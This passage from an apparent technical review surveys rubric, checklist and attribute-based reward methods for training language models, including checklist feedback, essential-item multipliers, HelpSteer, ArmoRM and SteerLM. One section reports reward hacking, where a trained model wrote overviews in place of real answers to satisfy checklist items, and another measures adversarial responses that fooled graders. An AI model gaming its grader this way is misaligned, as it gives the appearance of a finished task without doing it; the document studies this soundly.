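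On unadjusted scores, this reverses the 2025 result. A strong grader working item by item now gives a training signal that is, if anything, too effective at getting models to meet the items. Implicit aggregation scores higher only after the adjustment for length, which takes 52 points from the explicit model on HealthBench Hard and 19 from the implicit one. How heavily to penalise length is a value choice, which an item list leaves out if it has no item for brevity. A mild enough penalty would put the explicit model ahead again. NAVER trained most of its configurations only once, though differences this large are unlikely to be noise. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* makes a more controlled comparison, keeping the items and training algorithm the same and changing only the aggregation.

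NAVER used implicit aggregation in this stage of training but returned to an explicit weighted average in the next. In that later stage, Gemma wrote new items for 2,000 prompts, given the model's current responses alongside answers from four other models. The later stage added 3.1 points on HealthBench Hard and 1.5 on HealthBench Professional, before any adjustment for length, in the version of the model that answers without first writing out its reasoning. The earlier stage, with fixed rubrics and implicit aggregation, had added about 12 points on each.

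### Checklists drawn from flawed responses

Most requests to a chatbot have no reference answer to take the items from. For these, *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proposes reinforcement learning from checklist feedback, which finds the items by looking at how responses go wrong.

Four Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, wrote responses of varying quality to each request. The larger Qwen2.5-72B then listed the ways a response could fail, turned each into a yes/no question, and gave it an importance from 0 to 100. The team applied this method to 130,000 requests from WildChat. In a manual comparison on 50 other requests, the team preferred these checklists 56% of the time and checklists written from the request alone 38% of the time. The clearest advantage of the preferred checklists was that their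 items more often covered a single thing.

Qwen2.5-72B scores each yes/no question from 0 to 100, and the software averages 25 sampled scores to reduce noise. Language models are bad at checks such as whether a text contains the letter R at least three times. For these, the model also writes a short program, but only if it is confident that code can check the item exactly. The program returns 0 or 100, and the software averages that with the model's score.

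One of the paper's examples shows why averaging can help. A user asks for a Spanish translation of a greeting. One response is correct, and the other is a jumble of Spanish, Chinese and nonsense. A program that checks for Spanish text passes both, and so does the same grader when it rates the responses without a checklist. With the checklist, the grader gives the correct response 95.2 and the jumble 0. But averaging also weakens programs that are right. If a response breaks a rule about word count and the grader overlooks it, the item can still receive half its credit.

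To train the model, the software scores two responses to each request with the weighted average. It keeps the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one item, then applies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the higher-scoring response in each pair more likely relative to the other. The training uses only the order of the two scores, so an item's weight matters only when it changes which response scores higher.

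The table compares checklists with other ways of choosing the winner, all applied to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Skywork and ArmoRM are reward models. The first three benchmarks test whether a model follows detailed instructions, and the last two test general assistance.

| Source of preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 75.0 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
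| Skywork | 75.8 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 73.8 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Same grader, no checklist | 73.0 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Checklist | 77.3 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The fairest comparison for the checklist is the row above it, which uses the same grader and also averages 25 scores, but has no checklist. The model improved on all five benchmarks with the checklist and got worse on all five without it.

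The paper's title overstates the results in its table. Skywork gave better results on both tests of general assistance, and its lead on AlpacaEval remains after a correction for length (41.5 against 37.1). The IFEval gain also depends on a lenient version of the check, since checklist training raised the score only from 72.5 to 72.6 under the strict version. Checklists improved results on detailed instructions without losses elsewhere.

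The results also depended on how the team wrote the checklist items. Checklists written from the request alone left the model slightly below its starting point on IFEval (74.3) and raised its FollowBench score only to 72.8. Using the programs and the grader together worked better than using either alone. On FollowBench requests that restrict what an answer may cover, the model scored 66.4 with both, 59.2 with programs alone and 55.2 with the grader alone, compared with 60.0 before training.

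On RewardBench, checklists picked the better response less often than both reward models in three of the four categories. Their accuracy on safety was 71.4%, compared with 93.0% for Skywork. Viswanathan and colleagues say the method is not a substitute for safety training. A checklist derived from a request mostly checks whether the response fulfils that request, which is the wrong test if the model should refuse.

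The method also takes a lot of compute. Grading took 92 hours on eight H100 graphics processors, while training took about three hours. Reducing the samples per item from 25 to five cut grading to 40 hours and kept most of the benefit, but results on FollowBench were less consistent.

### An early sign of reward hacking

In their first experiments, Viswanathan and colleagues found that the trained model sometimes wrote a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself. This probably happened because many items are about whether a response covers something, and an overview can mention every point without developing any of them.

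To fix this, they added one item to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100. It requires the response to address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic information, and to use a tone that suits the context. This item is a person's value judgment added to 130,000 machine-written lists, much like the fixed numbers for the four labels in *Rubrics as Rewards*.

But the added item's influence shrinks as a checklist grows. It makes up a quarter of the score beside three other items of weight 100, and a tenth beside nine. Long checklists accompany complicated requests, where padding can raise the score most, so a fixed share of the total would be a stronger safeguard than a fixed weight. The added item also breaks the paper's rule that an item should cover one thing, because it combines relevance with tone.

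### Essential items that other items can't offset

A developer can also keep a weighted sum but stop it from rewarding responses that fail on something vital. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, did this at Huawei for questions about images, such as reading a chart or counting objects. Their items are either essential or additional, and the reward is

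$$r = m \sum_k w_k s_k$$

where $s_k$ is the score on item $k$. The multiplier $m$ is 0 if the response fails any essential item or only partly meets two or more of them, and 1 otherwise. A separate check sets the reward to 0 for endless repetition or mixed languages. Under this rule, the response that scored 0.78 in the earlier example despite a missing Essential item would get nothing.

However, a single wrong verdict on an essential item can wipe out the reward for a good response, so the verdicts have to be reliable. Yu and colleagues send about 61% of their items to programs. For a question about a time shown in an image, a language model finds the time stated in the response, and a program compares it with the correct one. The language model doesn't see the correct time, because it might copy it. Items that need judgment go to the same language model, which gives no, half or full credit.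 It never sees the image, because it could work out the answer from the picture and credit a response that hadn't given it.

The team tested these precautions on ordinary responses and on responses made to deceive the grader. The last two columns show how often bad responses received credit.

| Grading arrangement | Accuracy on ordinary responses | No final answer | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
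| Full method | 95.0% | 11.5% | 18.0% |
| Grader sees the image | 94.9% | 14.1% | 18.7% |
| Grader's access is unrestricted | 94.6% | 15.7% | 22.4% |
| No program checks | 95.3% | 15.1% | 21.2% |

A developer who tested only ordinary responses would have seen no need for any of the precautions. The errors in the last two columns matter more in training, because a model that finds one by chance will repeat it. Even the full method gave credit to 18% of the adversarial cases.

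Before applying the multiplier, the software stretches the scores on each item across the group of responses, so that small differences count in GRPO. As a result, whether a response counts as failing an essential item can depend on the other responses in the group. Suppose the pass mark is 0.5 and three responses score 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0 on an essential item. Stretching turns these scores into 0, 0.33 and 1. The middle response originally passed, but its new score is below 0.5, so it loses its entire reward. If the best response had also scored 0.6, both would have kept their rewards.

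Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on three public datasets and averaged its results over 15 benchmarks. The model scored 73.5 before training. Rewards that checked only the final answer raised this to 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4, and rubric rewards raised it to 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2. Most of the improvement came from checking the final answer, and the other rubric items added 0.8 to 1.7 points. For both methods, the team reported the checkpoint that scored best on these same benchmarks, so the scores are somewhat optimistic.

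### Weights from experts on one narrow task

Experts can weight the items for one task that a system performs thousands of times, though not for 20,000 different questions. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tried expert weighting at the investment company Vanguard, with a small model that rewrites users' questions as search queries.

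Experts graded about 100 rewritten questions and explained their grades. The team turned the explanations into four items with fixed weights: keeping the user's intent (0.35), keeping names and other key details (0.25), adding specific terms (0.25), and being well formed (0.15). A language model gives each rewritten question a score of 0, 1 or 2 on each item. Before training, the team checked that these scores agreed with expert grades it had set aside. The final reward combines the rubric score with an automatic score for how well the search worked.

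Bansal and colleagues wanted a finer-grained reward so that fewer GRPO groups would have identical scores throughout. If each response succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that all $G$ responses in a group succeed or all fail is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

For a hard question with $p = 0.1$ and groups of 8, this is 0.43. In practice, 93.5% of groups had no variation when the reward was 1 for finding the answer and 0 otherwise, probably because eight rewrites of one question tend to resemble each other and succeed or fail together.

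The team trained Qwen3-1.7B on general-knowledge questions from a public dataset. The middle column gives the percentage of questions whose answer appeared in the top three search results.

| Method | Answer in top three results | Groups with varied rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Original question, no rewriting | 71.91 | – |
| Success or failure only | 67.96 | 6.5 |
| Graded search score | 71.94 | 41.4 |
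| Graded search score and rubric | 74.00 | 44.6 |

The graded search score produced nearly all of the extra variation, but the model trained on it did no better than leaving the question unchanged. Adding the rubric barely changed the number of useful groups but still raised the result by 2 points, so the benefit came from the content of the rubric items. Two outside graders who never saw the rubric also rated the final answers slightly higher.

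Raising the rubric's share of the total reward from 0.15 to 0.45 made almost no difference, with results between 73.62 and 74.00. But the experiment kept the four item weights that experts had chosen, so it is unclear whether the experts' judgment about the balance between intent and wording mattered or whether any reasonable weights would have worked as well.

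## Attribute scores: learned weights and user-chosen targets

Vanguard's four items suit a system that performs one task. Other developers score every response on a few general qualities, such as correctness and clarity. People can rate enough responses on these qualities to train a model that predicts the ratings. But the scores lack detail, since a 2 out of 4 for correctness doesn't show which fact was wrong.

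### Five ratings per response

In 2023 Nvidia released HelpSteer, a dataset of 37,120 responses rated by about 200 annotators in the United States. Each response has a whole-number score from 0 to 4 on five attributes. *HELPSTEER* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) defines helpfulness as overall usefulness, correctness as accuracy and completeness, coherence as clarity and consistency, complexity as the expertise the writing reflects, and verbosity as the amount of detail. A 4 is not better than a 0 on complexity or verbosity, because a child and an engineer may want opposite ends of the scale.

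This design keeps an overall judgment of helpfulness, the kind of broad question that rubrics are meant to avoid, and adds four narrower judgments. Together, those four explained 73% of the variation in helpfulness. The rest was either noise or something annotators valued that the four didn't cover.

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) has fewer responses, 21,362, but more careful ratings, with at least three annotators per response. Agreement, measured with a version of Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), rose from 0.47 in the first batch to 0.79 in the final data for helpfulness, but only from 0.17 to 0.43 for coherence. Clearer guidelines helped, but the team also kept only the three ratings that agreed most and dropped responses on which annotators still differed widely. The final figures therefore overstate how well people agree.

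To predict the ratings, Nvidia added a linear layer with five outputs to two language models, Llama 3 70B and its own Nemotron-4 340B, and trained each to minimise the squared error. Training on the ratings probably matters, since the prompted graders that Rao and Callison-Burch tested did worse on HelpSteer2 than a constant guess.

Regression also gives the scores a fixed meaning, which rewards learned from comparisons lack. In Nvidia's models, a correctness score of 4 is the top of the annotators' scale on every prompt.

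### Nvidia's fixed weights

For training, Nvidia combined three of the five scores:

$$\text{goodness} = 0.65 \times \text{helpfulness} + 0.8 \times \text{correctness} + 0.45 \times \text{coherence}$$

When it tested the same 70B model on RewardBench, it also weighted complexity at 0.55 and verbosity at −0.4. The 340B model's five weights were 0.3 (misprinted as "0, 3"), 0.74, 0.46, 0.47 and −0.33.

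An example in the annotators' guidelines shows what the extra weights do. The prompt asks for a yes or no answer on whether a paragraph about a song contains any religious comments. The last two columns apply the 70B model's weights to the ratings in the guidelines.

| Response | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity | Training score | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
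| "No" | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 7.60 | 7.60 |
| A full sentence saying the same | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6.95 | 6.70 |

The penalty for verbosity costs the full sentence 0.80 points, and its higher complexity earns back 0.55.

Nvidia found these weights by searching for the values that best separated better responses from worse ones on RewardBench. The people and models that labelled the benchmark therefore determined how much correctness counts relative to coherence. The search also inflates the 340B model's score of 92.0 on the benchmark's main categories, but only slightly, because five weights can't overfit 2,985 comparisons by much.

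The exact weights reveal little about priorities, because helpfulness and correctness ratings have a correlation of 0.94 in HelpSteer2, so moving weight from one to the other would rarely change which response wins. Leaving verbosity out of the training score could have encouraged padding, but answers averaged 1,514 characters before reinforcement learning and 1,497 after it.

### ArmoRM: new weights for every prompt

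With fixed weights, safety counts as much for a question about fractions as for one about explosives. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, considered this too rigid, so they designed ArmoRM to weight safety heavily when a prompt could easily lead to a harmful response and much less in a mathematics lesson.

They started with a standard reward model, built on Llama 3 8B and already trained on comparisons, and froze it so that its parameters no longer changed. When the frozen model processes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, its last layer produces a list of 4,096 numbers, $h(x,y)$. The team then fitted a linear regression from these numbers to the ratings in eight datasets, which cover 19 attributes in total:

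$$r_i(x,y) = w_i^{\top} h(x,y), \qquad i = 1, \dots, 19$$

Because the large model stays frozen, this step runs on an ordinary processor. Using ratings also preserves how far apart two ratings are. When a developer turns ratings into comparisons, a pair rated 1 and 5 looks the same as a pair rated 2 and 3.

Most of the 19 scores rose with verbosity, so any average of them would have favoured long answers. The team subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each one:

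$$r'_i = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}$$

They chose each $\lambda_i$ so that the corrected score had no rank correlation with verbosity across UltraFeedback, a large set of rated responses. The correction holds on average for that dataset, but on other kinds of prompt it may penalise detail that the user needs or let padding through.

The weights come from a gating network, or gate, a small neural network with three hidden layers. Its only input is the frozen model's output for the prompt, without the response. It produces 19 weights $g_i(x)$ that are never negative and add up to 1, and the final score is

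$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\, r'_i(x,y)$$

To train the gate, the team used ten datasets of comparisons and the Bradley–Terry formula, with an extra scaling factor $\beta$:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (R_{\text{chosen}} - R_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

Training adjusts only the gate and the scaling factor $\beta$, which lets small differences between averages represent strong preferences. When $\beta$ is at its starting value of 100, a gap of 0.02 corresponds to an 88% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response.

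### One set of scores under two prompts

Suppose one user asks for help with fractions and another asks which cleaning products are safe to mix. The two responses get the same attribute scores, including 0.5 for verbosity. The numbers are invented, and the example weights three attributes instead of 19.

| Attribute | Score | $\lambda$ | Corrected score | Weight for fractions | Weight for cleaning products |
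|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Correctness | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Safety | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The response about fractions gets 0.28 + 0.40 + 0.03 = 0.71, and the one about cleaning products gets 0.14 + 0.16 + 0.18 = 0.48. A competing response with corrected scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 would lose for fractions with 0.54 but win for cleaning products with 0.74.

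The example also penalizes verbosity, even though none of the gate's weights are negative. Each corrected score includes a deduction for verbosity, so verbosity has an overall weight of −(0.4 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2) = −0.26 for fractions and −(0.2 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2) = −0.12 for cleaning products. The penalty for the same amount of detail is more than twice as large for fractions, although nobody decided that it should be.

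### Weights that people can read but did not choose

Anyone can print ArmoRM's 19 weights for a given prompt. Wang and colleagues argue that seeing the weights would expose a bias. If a score depended 40% on helpfulness and 60% on length, a developer could make it depend entirely on helpfulness. Their experiments measure only how often ArmoRM picks the better response, so they don't test whether reading the weights reveals a bias or changing them corrects it.

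ArmoRM's weights come from a gate with about 6.3 million parameters, fitted to annotators' preferences in ten existing datasets. No person set the weights, and they are not based on a written policy. OpenAI's rule-based rewards, by contrast, have about 20 fitted weights per response type and are based on a written policy. A developer can override one of ArmoRM's weights for a given prompt, but to learn how the gate sets weights for medical questions in general, they would have to run it on many such questions.

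Because the gate uses only the prompt, the trained model can't shift the weights in its favour by what it writes in its first reply, as it might with a grader that does its own weighing. In a longer conversation, the prompt includes the model's earlier replies, which could affect the weights.

### ArmoRM on old and new benchmarks

In 2024 ArmoRM scored close to a reward model more than 40 times its size on RewardBench. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which each model scored the better response higher. In the overall score, older datasets (the "prior sets") count half as much as each of the other categories.

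| Reward model | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Prior sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, 8B | 89.0 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 |
| Standard reward model, 8B | 83.6 | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 74.9 |
| Nvidia's HelpSteer2 model, 340B | 89.3 | 95.8 | 87.1 | 91.5 | 93.7 | 67.4 |

The prior sets flatter ArmoRM slightly in this comparison. Without them, Nvidia's model leads by 92.0 to 90.8.

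ArmoRM adds new layers to the standard model, which stays frozen, so its gain of 5.4 points came from those layers and the data used to fit them. Nearly all of the gain was in hard chat and reasoning. The table has no version of ArmoRM with fixed weights, so the gate's own contribution is unknown.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that the best models exceed 95% on RewardBench and considers the benchmark no longer relevant for comparing them. It adds that GPT-4 supplied the correct answers for some of the hard chat pairs, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. Nvidia lists ArmoRM among these models, so part of its gain in the hard chat category may reflect agreement with GPT-4.

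ArmoRM did much worse on tests with checkable answers. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) measured how well reward models separate correct from incorrect responses on knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction-following questions. ArmoRM's average area under the curve was 0.599, meaning a randomly chosen correct response would outscore an incorrect one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its result for mathematics was 0.659, far below its 97.3% for reasoning on RewardBench.

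*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) asks reward models to pick the best of four responses, mostly to new prompts written by people. Scores were about 20 points lower on average than on the first RewardBench. INF-ORM, a 70B reward model, fell from 95.0 to 76.5. The top score was 84.1, from Skywork-Reward-V2, a newer 8B model. ArmoRM isn't among the 21 top models in the paper's table, where the lowest score is 72.5.

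People still use it, though. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, report that in July 2026 it was one of the two most downloaded dedicated reward models they tested. It preferred the safe response in 84.8% of 1,183 pairs, compared with 92.2% for a Skywork model of the same size. It was 90.5% accurate on information hazards but 76.4% accurate on discrimination, a difference that a single overall safety figure would not show.

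*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) uses ArmoRM's separate attributes to test training methods designed to handle mixtures of preferences not encountered in training.

### Looking inside ArmoRM

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared how ArmoRM and a single-output Skywork reward model arrive at their scores. In a single-output model, the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the last layer, and those weights define a direction. Nadaf could locate where a preference for one response over another forms by measuring how far each layer's output points in that direction.

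Skywork reached half of the final score gap between two responses about 90% of the way through its layers, for all four kinds of comparison tested. ArmoRM reached that point earlier, on average 64% to 78% of the way through depending on the kind of comparison, with much more variation between pairs. The ten components that contributed most in ArmoRM also overlapped less from one kind of comparison to another than Skywork's did.

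Nadaf attributes the earlier and more variable pattern to ArmoRM's many attributes and its gate, but the analysis can't support the claim about the gate. ArmoRM's weights change with the prompt, so it has no single reward direction. Nadaf used the plain average of the 19 attribute directions, which leaves the gate out. The attributes can't have shaped the inner layers either, because those layers came from a reward model with one output and stayed frozen. The difference between the two models may instead come from their earlier training.

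In another experiment, Nadaf swapped the output of one component at a time between a better and a worse response and measured how much the reward changed. The components that contributed most to the sum were not the ones that changed the reward most when swapped. In ArmoRM, the average rank correlation between the two measures was −0.03, but this comes from only three pairs of responses. Even if people can read a score as a sum of 19 attributes, they may be unable to trace how the model arrived at each attribute's score.

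Nadaf also tested for biases and found that ArmoRM favoured confident wording and heavy formatting, while Skywork penalised both. Each result is based on only two pairs of responses, so a larger test is needed to check them.

### SteerLM: a target instead of weights

SteerLM, which Nvidia introduced in 2023, uses attribute scores as instructions to the trained model. The HelpSteer paper describes four steps.

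First, developers train a model to predict attribute scores from human ratings. For HelpSteer, Nvidia used Llama 2 13B to predict nine scores: the five HelpSteer attributes, plus quality, creativity, humour and toxicity from an older dataset called Open Assistant. Next, this model labels a collection of prompts and responses. The developers then fine-tune a language model to reproduce each response $y$ from its prompt $x$ and its list of scores $a$, which means maximising

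$$\log Q_\theta(y \mid a, x)$$

where $Q_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$. A poor response can stay in the data, because its low scores mark it as an example of low quality. An optional last step, called bootstrapping, has the fine-tuned model write new responses and trains it further on good ones. Nvidia skipped this in its HelpSteer experiments because the gains were minimal.

When someone uses the model, the prompt includes the scores they want. Nvidia's default in 2023 was 4 for every attribute except creativity, humour and toxicity, which it set to 0. With those settings, a Llama 2 70B model scored 7.54 out of 10 on MT Bench, a test in which GPT-4 grades answers to two-part requests. The same model fine-tuned on the same responses without scores got 6.29. Reinforcement learning on a public set of comparisons reached 7.21 with about five times the computing power.

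Users could also adjust the style of the answers. Raising the verbosity target increased their average length from 422 to 1,125 characters. Raising the complexity target had a much smaller effect, moving the reading level from US grade 8.5 to 9.1.

A target can express a preference for a medium amount of detail, which a weighted sum can't. A user can set verbosity to 2, for example, whereas a weight of −0.4 on verbosity always gives a shorter answer a higher score if nothing else changes. With targets, the developer also doesn't have to decide in advance how much detail is worth compared with correctness.

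The trade-off returns when the model can't meet all the targets. If a user asks for perfect correctness and minimal detail on a question that needs a long answer, the model has to miss one target, and the user has no way to say which matters more. The outcome depends on which responses in the training data had similar scores.

The same target scores can also produce different kinds of answers depending on the raters and the responses they rated. Responses in HelpSteer2 were about three times as long as those in HelpSteer, and Nvidia found that setting complexity and verbosity to 2 now worked better than setting them to 4.

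Words may make better targets than arbitrary labels. Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, sorted summaries into five levels by their reward and trained models to write for a requested level. GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to those of a PPO-trained model 50% of the time when the levels had names from "Horrible" to "Excellent", but only 36% of the time when the levels were new tokens with no prior meaning. A model trained on longer free-form comments did no better than its starting point.

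*Steerable by Design* (2026) includes a baseline model fine-tuned on 361,018 conversations, each with a SteerLM-style list of attributes and levels before the question.

### Making the output match the target

The original SteerLM training teaches the model to imitate existing responses labeled with attribute scores. It never checks whether a new response has the scores that the user requested. If few responses in the data are both fully correct and very brief, the model has little to imitate when a user asks for that combination. The labels are predictions, so the model also learns the predictor's mistakes.

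SteerLM 2.0, which Nvidia introduced with HelpSteer2, uses the reward model to define what the trained model should produce. By Bayes' rule, the ideal probability of a response $y$, given a prompt and a target, is

$$P(y \mid a, x) \propto P(a \mid x, y)\, P(y \mid x)$$

Here $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability that an ordinary fine-tuned model writes the response, and $P(a \mid x, y)$ is the probability that the response has the target scores. The reward model predicts a single number for each attribute, so Nvidia spreads each prediction over the possible ratings with a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 centred on the rescaled prediction. A response gets a high ideal probability if the fine-tuned model is likely to write it and its predicted scores are close to the target.

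Training then minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another that equals 0 when they match:

$$\min_\theta\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P(y \mid a, x)\,\|\,Q_\theta(y \mid a, x)\bigr)$$

Nobody can list every possible response, so the method estimates this from samples. The original SteerLM model, $Q'$, writes ten responses to each prompt, and each one gets a weight

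$$w_i = \frac{P(a \mid x, y_i)\, P(y_i \mid x)}{Q'(y_i \mid a, x)}$$

The division corrects for the fact that $Q'$ writes some responses more often than others. After rescaling so that the ten weights add up to 1, the software compares each weight $w'_i$ with $b'_i$, the corresponding share under the model in training. The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta L \approx -\sum_{i=1}^{10} (w'_i - b'_i)\, \nabla_\theta \log Q_\theta(y_i \mid a, x)$$

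The model in training starts as a copy of $Q'$, so every share $b'_i$ begins at 0.1. Training makes a response close to the target, with a weight of 0.30, more likely with a strength of 0.30 − 0.1 = 0.20. It makes a response with a weight of 0.02 less likely with a strength of 0.1 − 0.02 = 0.08. Once the shares match the weights, these ten responses no longer change the model.

This pushes the model towards the target scores but doesn't guarantee that it matches them, since the predicted scores may be wrong and all ten samples may be far from the target. Nvidia also used only one target in this training: 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 2 for complexity and verbosity. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that in theory the method needs many combinations of scores. They don't report how closely responses matched the target, so their results show how good the answers were but not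 how well a user could steer them.

### Comparing the training methods

The HelpSteer2 experiments compared SteerLM with iterative DPO and PPO, using Llama 3 70B as both the trained model and the basis of the reward model. PPO maximised the weighted goodness score. Iterative DPO learned first from human helpfulness ratings, then from pairs of the model's own responses, one with the highest goodness score and one with the lowest. The table also includes fine-tuning without any reward. AlpacaEval figures are corrected for length.

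| Method | MT Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 7.96 | 0.603 | 32.9 | 39.6 |
| Iterative DPO | 8.09 | 0.633 | 29.2 | 42.5 |
| PPO | 8.13 | 0.563 | 33.2 | 39.9 |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 0.592 | 31.1 | 39.3 |
| SteerLM 2.0, two rounds | 8.28 | 0.591 | 29.9 | 39.1 |

No method did best on every test. SteerLM 2.0 had the highest MT Bench score but did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning on the other three tests. Nvidia suggests that it suits MT Bench because comparing ten similar responses teaches the model to satisfy several requirements at once. However, the team also used MT Bench to choose which version of each model to keep, so those scores deserve the least weight. Iterative DPO did best on TruthfulQA, which tests factual accuracy, and on Arena-Hard, though many of the Arena-Hard differences are within the margin of error, which is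 more than two points either way.

The experiment doesn't isolate the choice between weights and targets, because the training data and compute also differed. PPO trained on HelpSteer2's prompts, while SteerLM 2.0 used 20,000 prompts from another dataset and ten responses to each. Nvidia lists 1,184 node-hours for SteerLM 2.0, on machines with eight graphics processors each, and 32 for PPO after the initial fine-tuning, though much of SteerLM 2.0's time went on text generation that the team hadn't optimised.

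## Whether the stated weights are the real weights

ArmoRM's gate never assigns a negative weight, yet its scores penalise verbosity, so the weights alone don't fully show what it rewards. Even in a plain weighted average, an item can have much more or less influence than its weight suggests, because graders score passing and failing responses further apart on some items than on others.

### Weight times reward gain

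*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* calls this separation the item's reward gain. Let $v_k$ be the grader's verdict on item $k$, and let $y_k$ be 1 if a response truly meets the item and 0 if it doesn't. The reward gain is the difference between the grader's average verdicts in the two cases:

$$\Delta_k = \mathbb{E}[v_k \mid y_k = 1] - \mathbb{E}[v_k \mid y_k = 0]$$

Meeting the item raises a response's expected score by $w_k \Delta_k$, so an item's real influence is its weight times its gain.

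Suppose a medical rubric has two items, each with a weight of 0.5. The first is whether the response states the dose of a drug, and the grader's scores average 0.95 when it does and 0.05 when it doesn't. The second is whether the tone is reassuring, and the scores average 0.70 when it is and 0.40 when it isn't.

| Item | Weight | Gain | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the dose | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
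| Has a reassuring tone | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 |

The dose item counts three times as much as the tone item, although the rubric gives them equal weight. A response that meets only the dose item scores 0.675 on average, and one that meets only the tone item scores 0.375.

Yes/no verdicts have the same problem. Their gain is the share of "yes" answers among responses that meet the item minus the share among those that fail it. If a grader always answers "yes", the gain is 0 and the item has no influence at any weight. In tests by Peng and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B reached a balanced accuracy of 71.6% on coding records. On a single item, that accuracy would mean a gain of 0.43.

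On PointRubric, a dataset with a true label for every item, the yes/no verdicts of the small model Mistral-7B had an average gain of 0.71, with a standard deviation of 0.37. Some of that spread is probably noise, because each prompt has only a few responses to estimate a gain from.

### When uneven gains reverse a ranking

The paper splits the difference between two responses' scores into three parts. With $K$ equally weighted items, an average gain of $\bar\Delta$, and $S_i$ and $S_j$ for the number of items that responses $i$ and $j$ meet,

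$$R_i - R_j = \underbrace{\frac{\bar\Delta\,(S_i - S_j)}{K}}_{\text{base signal}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (\Delta_k - \bar\Delta)(y_{ik} - y_{jk})}_{\text{gain imbalance}} + \text{residual}$$

The base signal is what the difference would be if every item had the average gain. The gain imbalance depends on which response meets the high-gain items, and items that both responses meet cancel out. The residual contains the grader's deviations from its usual verdicts.

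Suppose three items have gains of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, and the residual is 0. Response P meets the last two items and response Q meets only the first. The base signal puts P ahead by 0.17, but the imbalance subtracts 0.27, so Q wins by 0.10 despite meeting fewer items. If P had met the first two items and Q only the third, the imbalance would have added 0.13 to P's lead.

The team tested this with two graders on PointRubric and on RubricHub-6, which has 16 items per prompt and six responses by GPT-6 Astra. The table shows how often adding the grader's log-odds with equal weights put the right response ahead.

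| Grader and dataset | Imbalance helps the right response | Imbalance hurts it |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, PointRubric | 99.00% | 86.44% |
| Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | 97.24% | 75.71% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | 98.08% | 94.25% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 | 98.26% | 89.90% |

The stronger grader makes fewer of these mistakes but doesn't eliminate them.

In this test, the "right" response is the one that meets more items, which assumes that all items matter equally. If the dose were three times as important as the tone, some of the reversals would be improvements. The results show how well a score recovers a count of items, so a developer who considers some items more important than others would need a different test.

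### Why equalising the gains backfired

One remedy is to divide each weight by the item's gain. In the two-item example, weights of 0.25 for the dose and 0.75 for the tone would give both items an influence of 0.225. The team tried an ideal version, using true labels that a developer wouldn't normally have. They shifted and rescaled each item's scores so that responses that failed the item averaged 0 and responses that met it averaged 1.

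The rankings got worse after the correction. The share of prompts on which every response was in the right order fell from 75.30% to 70.26% with Mistral-7B on PointRubric, and from 36.99% to 21.95% with Qwen3.6-27B on RubricHub-6. This measure is strict, since one reversed pair makes the whole ranking count as wrong. Before the correction, Mistral-7B had 93.49% of individual pairs on PointRubric in the right order, compared with 75.30% of full rankings.

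The correction removes the imbalance but magnifies the grader's errors. If a verdict is 0.15 too high, dividing by 0.9 turns the error into 0.17 for the dose item, while dividing by 0.3 turns it into 0.50 for the tone item, which is half the difference between failing the item and meeting it. Items often have small gains because they are ambiguous or hard to check, so the correction amplifies some of the least reliable verdicts.

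The tone item's low influence therefore partly protects the ranking, but it also means that tone and dose count unequally despite the decision to weight them equally. Raising the weight on tone would increase its influence but also add noise. A clearer item or a better grader could increase the gain itself.

### Clipping extreme scores

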